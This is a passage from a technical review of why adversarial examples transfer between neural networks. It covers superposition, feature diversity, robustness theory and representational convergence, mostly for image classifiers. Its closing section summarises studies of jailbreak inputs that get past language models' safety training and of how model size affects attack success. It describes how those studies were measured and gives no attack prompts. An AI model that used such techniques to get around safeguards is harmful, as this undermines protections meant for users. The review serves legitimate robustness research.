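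On CIFAR-10, the average correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. One attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". A ResNet-50 showed the same trend, with the correlation falling from 0.80 to 0.33. Its accuracy was above 94% at every width, so the poor accuracy of the narrowest transformers doesn't explain the trend.

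However, some of the increase in narrow layers would occur even if attacks did not follow the predicted pattern. The pushes on all ten classes depend on how the perturbation moves the bottleneck's activity, and in two dimensions there are few ways to move. Among random movements that favour the new class over the original, the average cosine with the predicted direction is 0.64 in two dimensions but only 0.26 in ten. A correlation of 0.89 suggests that attacks follow the predicted pattern more closely than random movements would.

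The prediction that narrow networks are easier to fool did not hold for these transformers. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the attack limited to changing each pixel value by at most 2 brightness levels (a maximum-norm budget). The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of correct answers that the attack made wrong.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share spoiled |
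|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 57.6% | 11.5% | 80.0% |
| **3** | 78.2% | 12.9% | 83.5% |
| **5** | 87.5% | 13.4% | 84.7% |
| **10** | 89.1% | 13.8% | 84.5% |

Stevinson and colleagues also tested the transformers on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. Accuracy on these images rose with clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack barely changed, so reducing the crowding of features made the networks no safer. They conclude that low capacity alone doesn't explain adversarial vulnerability. In the linear networks, having as many dimensions as classes removed adversarial examples, but in the transformers the attack still spoiled 84.5% of correct answers. Superposition is enough to cause vulnerability in the small networks, but image classifiers must have other weaknesses, or superposition in earlier layers that the experiment didn't measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition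 is sufficient, not necessary.

They also measured how closely the arrangement of classes agreed between networks trained with different seeds. A value of 1 means that the same pairs of classes overlap to the same relative degree:

| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| **0.3** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| **0.5** | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
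| **1.0** | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

As the bottleneck widens, agreement between networks falls on CIFAR-10, hardly changes on CIFAR-100, and rises on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Agreement should fall on all three if it arises because narrow layers leave less freedom in arranging the classes, so a narrow bottleneck isn't generally what makes networks agree. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that agreement comes from the data, because networks place classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, close together.

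In a supporting experiment in the appendix, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the order of the classes became random from one run to the next. The researchers' explanation is that nothing pushes a network to place two classes close together if it almost never confuses them. Adversarial examples should then transfer less well between very accurate networks with a narrow bottleneck, but the paper does not test transfer between image classifiers of the same or different widths.

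### Two effects of weight decay

A layer can also lose dimensions without a bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384-dimensional layers on CIFAR-10, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. As it rose, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and interference rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may make networks more vulnerable.

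Demontis and colleagues found that weight decay made a digit classifier less vulnerable. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results from Stevinson and colleagues, who measured what successful attacks looked like and don't report accuracy under attack at different levels of weight decay. Demontis and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded. Their classifier also had 50 units per layer and only two classes, so it had plenty of dimensions for its class directions.

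A result from Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, suggests how both effects could be real. They bound the most that a layer can stretch a perturbation by the overall size of its weights times a factor that grows as the layer's strength becomes concentrated in fewer directions. In the simplest case, a weight matrix $W$ stretches $k$ perpendicular directions equally and flattens all the others. Its greatest stretch is then

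$$\|W\|_2=\frac{\|W\|_F}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay lowers $\|W\|_F$, which makes the layer less sensitive, but it may also lower $k$, which makes it more sensitive. If $k$ fell from 29 to 6, the weights would have to shrink by a factor of 2.2 just to keep the greatest stretch the same. Shrinking the weights can also narrow the margins between class scores, so measuring accuracy under attack is the only sure way to tell which effect is larger.

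Having fewer effective dimensions could also help explain why regularised surrogates transfer well, if the data then determine how the remaining features are arranged. This is less plausible for the digit classifiers, because with only two classes there are almost no features to arrange.

### Changing superposition and robustness directly

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect in both directions between feature packing and adversarial vulnerability. They used small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. The networks stored more features per unit when each feature was rarer in the data. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack.

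Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Activating one feature in a pair pushes the other's output below zero, and the network sets negative outputs to zero, so the interference does little harm. When Gorton and Lewis trained the networks adversarially, they stored fewer features per unit and became more robust, often by more than the reduced crowding would predict. The arrangement of features seems to matter as well as their number. But all the networks had 20 hidden units, so the experiment varied crowding by changing the data, not the capacity.

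Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the adversarial training with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, meant to represent robust and non-robust features. The networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. This links superposition to non-robust features, but the design made the result likely because weak features had values of at most 0.2, while the perturbation budget, a tenth of the average input length, works out to about 1 or more.

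Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a real image classifier, so they looked for signs of it in ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The more robust networks were easier to describe accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. Shi and colleagues caution that other differences between the networks could affect this measure. Gorton and Lewis also say superposition can explain transfer, but they didn't test this.

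Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that the effect of adversarial training depends on capacity. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly the network uses them. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all the activity, the effective number of features is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

The feature count $F$ is 10 when ten features are equally active, and lower if a few of them dominate. Adversarial training does not always reduce $F$, which suggests that robustness does not always require less superposition. In single-layer digit classifiers, adversarial training reduced $F$ in the narrowest networks, with 8 units or filters, but increased it in the widest, with 512 units or 64 filters. Widening a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from a quarter of its normal width to double also shifted the effect of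 adversarial training strongly towards more features.

At normal width, adversarial training reduced the number of features by up to half in the ResNet's early layers and increased it up to fourfold in the deepest ones. Harder tasks shifted the effect towards fewer features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some. Their feature count depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's features, so they recommend using the count only to compare networks measured the same way.

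## Whether larger models learn more diverse or more similar features

A larger network may learn more features, so an attack built on a small surrogate may reverse too few of them to change the larger network's prediction. That would explain why larger undefended ImageNet targets misclassify fewer transferred examples. But networks may also learn increasingly similar features as they grow, in which case attacks should transfer more easily between large networks.

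### A vote over 3 features and over 30

The first idea, the feature-diversity hypothesis, needs three premises:

1. A larger target bases its decision on more distinct features than a smaller one.
2. A perturbation built on a small surrogate reverses the surrogate's features but leaves most of the target's other features intact.
3. The target gives those other features enough weight to outvote the reversed ones.

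Suppose each feature casts one vote for or against the correct class, and an attack reverses the three features that a small surrogate uses. The table shows the votes for and against the correct class in four different targets:

| Target | Before | After | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The surrogate's 3 features** | 3–0 | 0–3 | Wrong |
| **30 distinct features, including those 3** | 30–0 | 27–3 | Right |
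| **10 copies of each of the 3** | 30–0 | 0–30 | Wrong |
| **30 distinct features, with 10 votes for each of the 3** | 57–0 | 27–30 | Wrong |

The second target survives because all three premises hold. The third target has 30 units but only three distinct features, so the first premise fails. In the fourth target, the extra features carry too little weight. The second premise would fail if the perturbation also reversed 13 of the other 27 features, and the second target would then lose the vote by 14 to 16.

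Diversity should protect a target more against transferred attacks than against white-box ones. Suppose each feature's vote starts at 1 and falls by 1 for each unit the image moves along that feature's own direction, and all the directions are perpendicular. A white-box attack then needs a perturbation of length 1.7 to cancel the lead in the three-feature target and 5.5 in the 30-feature target. An attack built on the three-feature surrogate needs 1.7 against the three-feature target and 17.3 against the 30-feature target. The larger target therefore requires a perturbation about three times as long in a white-box attack, but ten times as long in a transferred one. If the larger target were just smoother, with the same features as the smaller one but gentler slopes, both kinds of attack would need to grow by the same factor.

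Djilani and colleagues did not find this pattern in the larger adversarially trained targets they tested. However, most of the transferred attacks on those targets came from a large surrogate, and the hypothesis concerns attacks from small surrogates.

### What extra width adds

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues tested the first premise fairly directly, though not with transfer in mind. They trained wide networks, then removed all but a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, without retraining. In a network that distinguished odd from even digits, about 50 of the 512 neurons were enough to classify almost all the training images correctly. A wide ResNet needed about 100 of 512 on CIFAR-10 and about 200 of 1,024 on CIFAR-100.

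A subset of this size also contained nearly all the information in the full layer. A linear map could use it to reconstruct the activity of every neuron almost perfectly, and the remaining errors looked like independent noise. Doimo and colleagues conclude that extra neurons learn new features only up to a critical width, beyond which they copy features the network already has. Accuracy still improves because the network averages over these noisy copies, which reduces error.

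A network well past the critical width therefore resembles the third target in the table. It has several times as many neurons as it needs but few additional features to outweigh the reversed ones. This comparison assumes that the copies respond alike to a perturbation, which the experiment didn't test because it used ordinary images. The experiment also examined only the last hidden layer, so earlier layers could be more diverse.

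The copies appeared only in networks that were trained with weight decay and fitted all their training data. ImageNet classifiers often don't fit all their training data, so extra width may still give them new features. If so, feature diversity could help explain the ImageNet results even if it doesn't increase with width on CIFAR-10.

Extra directions may also be too weak to matter much. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) measures how many directions the activity in a language model's feed-forward layers occupies as the layers get wider, using one count that is sensitive to weak directions and another that is dominated by strong ones. In a model with 130 million parameters, the first count grew in proportion to width to the power 1.07 and the second to width to the power 0.60, so doubling the width multiplied the first by about 2.1 but the second by only about 1.5. This casts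 some doubt on the third premise, although a direction with little variation can still affect the output if later layers give it a large weight.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* that when a network is large relative to its training set, many of its layers preserve and pass on one dominant component. This component was unique to each network, while representations outside it were often similar across widths and depths. If the component also affects the input gradient, it could make a large network a poor surrogate. But because many layers carry the same component, it doesn't give a target the diverse features that would help outweigh those an attack changes.

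### Making two networks use different features

If shared features cause transfer, making two networks' features less alike should reduce it. Wiedeman and Wang tested this on handwritten digits in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They first trained pairs of convolutional networks with the same architecture, varying how far apart the weights in each pair were. This distance did not correlate with transfer. Even when the weights were far apart, the networks' late features were almost linear transformations of each other, on both ordinary and adversarial images.

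They then trained pairs of networks with a penalty on the correlation between their features. This considerably reduced the transfer of FGSM and PGD attacks under both the maximum and Euclidean norms, in convolutional and fully connected networks, and hardly changed accuracy on clean images. The benefit shrank as the perturbations grew from 0.05 to 0.2, perhaps because large perturbations produce images unlike anything in the training data.

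This is good evidence that feature similarity affects transfer at a fixed size, since the networks kept their architecture. It is weaker evidence for the diversity hypothesis, which is about the variety of features within one large network rather than differences between two networks. The penalty might also have changed the networks' sensitivity or smoothness.

A second experiment separated capacity from diversity more directly. Wiedeman and Wang built an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, with two parallel paths through its narrowest part. A penalty discouraged the paths from encoding the image alike, so an attack that corrupted one reconstruction might leave the other recognisable. Making the narrow part wider and deeper didn't always reduce transfer between the paths. Increasing the number of separate layers in the paths, from two of six to all six,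 consistently made it more likely that at least one reconstruction survived. Extra capacity helped reliably here only when it let the two paths process the image differently.

### The universal law of robustness

A mathematical result often comes up in arguments that large models should be more robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $p$ the number of parameters. If the labels have noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the model's training error falls below it by $\tau$, then, up to logarithmic factors,

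$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\tau\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\operatorname{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $\operatorname{Lip}(f)$ is the model's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output changes with its input. Quadrupling the parameters halves this lower bound. About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit the data, but keeping the Lipschitz constant at a fixed size requires about $nd$ parameters.

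The theorem assumes that the model's output varies smoothly with its weights and that the weights aren't enormous. It also assumes isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. Because the function is nearly constant, the chance that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. Among $N$ such functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most

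$$N\,e^{-nd/L^2}=e^{\log N-nd/L^2}$$

A family with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like a finite collection of $N$ members, where $\log N\approx p$. A good fit is therefore very unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to $L\ge\sqrt{nd/p}$. Training a small network to imitate a large one doesn't avoid this limit, because it improves the bound by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

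Bubeck and Sellke also give what they call a highly speculative estimate for real images. They guess that ImageNet's effective dimension, the number of dimensions in which its images vary, is about a hundred times smaller than its number of pixel values. With 14 million images, a good robust model would then need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension. Multiplying that by 14 million gives 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those networks. They warn that such estimates may not suit the theorem, since the scale of the data matters too.

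### Why the law doesn't establish diversity

The universal law of robustness sets a lower limit on how steep a model must be, but a larger model can be much steeper than that. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) showed how much the size of this gap depends on the model. They measured sensitivity as the length of the input times the length of the output's gradient, so that the measure doesn't depend on the input's scale.

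Random-features models are two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. For many common activation functions, their sensitivity grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$, however many neurons they have, so adding parameters does not make them robust even when they have enough to satisfy the universal law. In a model based on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a very wide network learns, sensitivity does fall to about $\sqrt{nd/p}$ if the activation function is even, meaning that it gives the same output for $z$ and $-z$. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore have very different sensitivities.

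Other work changes the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that a number of parameters proportional to $n$, rather than $nd$, may be enough for some data distributions. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extends the law to models with several outputs, such as a classifier's class scores, and to some data that are less concentrated or not independent. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes versions for common classification losses. These results clarify when a model must be large to be smooth, but not which features a large model learns.

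An example from the original paper shows how a model can be smooth without having diverse features. Place a smooth bump around every training image, with a height equal to that image's label:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n g\big(\|x-x_i\|\big)\,y_i$$

The function $g$ is 1 at the training image and falls smoothly to 0 at a distance of 1. If the images are at least that far apart, the model fits every label and has a bounded Lipschitz constant. It uses $n(d+1)$ parameters, about as many as the law requires. But those parameters only store the training images and their labels, not general patterns, such as fur or wheels, that could help classify a new image.

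For models with fewer parameters, Bubeck and Sellke first project the images onto $p/n$ directions and then place the bumps. A larger model therefore uses more input directions in this construction, but the theorem does not imply that an ordinary large network does the same. The theorem better supports the claim that a larger target is less sensitive, which is already part of the gradient-based explanation.

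### Why very wide networks may have similar gradients

The opposite hypothesis is that larger networks become more alike. One version follows from the theory of infinitely wide networks. With suitable starting weights and a small learning rate, such a network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts a new image's label from its similarity to the training images. At the end of training with squared error, its average prediction is

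$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta(x,X)^\top\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training images and labels, and $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between images. The kernel depends on the architecture but not on the random starting weights. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data, should therefore have increasingly similar input gradients as they become wider.

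Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, compared the infinite-width limit with real two-layer networks of 1,000 and 10,000 units. They trained three networks from different starting weights on each of two tasks, recognizing handwritten digits and telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10. The loss gradients of all three networks clustered around the gradient of the infinite-width model. Adversarial examples built from the kernel reduced the networks' accuracy about as much as white-box attacks did, eventually to 0%.

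Suppose we split two networks' gradients into shared and private parts, as before, and each private part is as long as the shared part. The gradient alignment is then 0.5. If widening both networks halves the length of the private parts, the alignment rises to 0.8. Transfer should improve in both directions, which would help explain why the wider of the two ordinarily trained ResNets tested by Mądry and colleagues was the better surrogate.

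The theory is less informative about networks of different designs. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the main features of the kernels looked similar across fully connected networks with one to five layers and convolutional networks with one or two. They suggest this could explain transfer between depths, because the kernel for a deep fully connected network is a simple function of the kernel for a shallower one. But similar features don't guarantee equally similar gradients, and the seed experiment covered only one architecture.

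Ordinary training also breaks the theory's assumptions. In the two-layer experiment, the learning rate was small and the second layer stayed at its starting weights. With larger learning rates, a network's kernel usually changes substantially during training, so two wide networks could still end up with different gradients.

### Do larger models represent images alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different networks represent the same data in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and train on more data and tasks. One reason they give is that a larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, so different networks can find the same one. They also argue that networks favour simple solutions, and that larger networks do so more strongly. This conflicts with the idea that extra capacity leads a surrogate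 to learn more details that other networks don't.

One study compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. It measured the similarity of two models by finding each image's nearest neighbours in each model's representation and calculating the proportion that the two models had in common. Models that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were. The study grouped models by performance, not size, so it mainly shows that capable models are alike.

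Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models when the text was a caption for the image, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether the low score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or large remaining differences. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, though models trained on the same kind of data still agree with each other much more.

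Some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with width and depth even when two representations are unrelated. For one standard score, centred kernel alignment, the chance level grows roughly in proportion to $D/N$, where $D$ is the layer's width and $N$ is the number of images. With the same images, a layer of 2,048 units has a chance level about four times that of a layer of 512.

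Depth inflates scores when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances to find a high score by luck, while two 48-layer models give 2,304. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the image pairings and recalculated the final score. A score indicates real agreement only if it exceeds those from the shuffled comparisons.

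After this correction, convergence in the overall arrangement of images largely disappeared. Models still agreed about which images are neighbours, but no longer about how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) also found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that neighbour agreement still grows with model size after correction. The evidence therefore supports a limited form of convergence, in which larger models agree more about which inputs are similar.

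High similarity scores don't guarantee that attacks will transfer. The scores compare how models represent ordinary images, while an attack depends on how a model's output changes when an image is slightly altered. Two models could agree about every natural image and still have gradients that point in different directions.

Diversity and convergence are also compatible, since large networks could all learn the same extra features. As in the earlier calculation with shared and extra features, the two ideas differ in how easily attacks would transfer between large networks.

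Existing transfer results support convergence more strongly for width than for depth. Adversarial examples transferred between the wide ResNets with ordinary training almost every time. In the digit experiments of Wu and colleagues, however, they transferred less often between the two deepest networks than between the two shallowest. If added depth made gradients converge, transfer should have been higher between the deeper pair, unless the lower sensitivity of those networks offset the effect.

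### Language models of different sizes

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured similarity and transfer across 20 language models from three families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave every model the same adversarial inputs, which were meant to get past its safety training, and sampled ten responses to each. For each pair of models, they measured an input's strength as the average score of the first model's ten responses, and counted the input as successful on the second model if that model's best response scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

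For each pair of models, AUROC measured how well an input's strength on the first model predicted its success on the second. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a randomly chosen input that failed. A value of 0.5 means the first model gives no useful ranking, and 1 means it ranks the inputs perfectly. A separate measure of similarity compared the models' nearest neighbours among 10,000 harmless prompts.

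Pairs with very similar representations never had poor predictions, while less similar pairs had both good and poor ones. The relationship was much tighter when both models had at least 14 billion parameters. This supports the idea that similar representations lead to shared weaknesses. Similarity was measured on harmless prompts, so it can't simply reflect the models' refusals. But only six models had at least 14 billion parameters, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so some of the tighter relationship may come from shared families instead of size.

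The measure also doesn't give a transfer rate. Suppose we rank ten inputs by their strength on a first model. If only the strongest fools one target and the strongest eight fool another, AUROC is 1 for both, although the second target is fooled eight times as often.

Angell and colleagues also averaged the transfer scores in the two directions for each pair of models, so the experiment can't show whether transfer is easier from small to large or from large to small. For example, a pair that scored 0.9 from small to large and 0.6 in reverse would have the same average, 0.75, as a pair that scored 0.75 both ways.

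Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested how size alone affects a target's robustness, using direct attacks instead of transfer. They trained models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on several classification tasks and, for each model, counted only the examples it had classified correctly before the attack. The Pythia models ranged from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters.

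The effect of size depended on the task. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, a white-box attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to decide which of two words was longer.

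The diversity hypothesis could explain some of this. A film review contains many clues to its author's opinion, so a larger model may learn more of them, while the word-length task depends only on the lengths of two words. But emails also contain many clues about whether they are spam, and the larger model did worse on that task. Better clean accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either. Between the smallest and largest Pythia models, minimum accuracy rose from 86.1% to 95.5% on film reviews and from 87.6% to 96.0% on word lengths, but robustness clearly improved only on film reviews.

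Size had a more consistent effect during adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. After training, they also often resisted new kinds of attack better. Howe and colleagues suggest this is why larger safety-trained Qwen2.5 models were steadily harder to attack on a task that involved refusing harmful requests.
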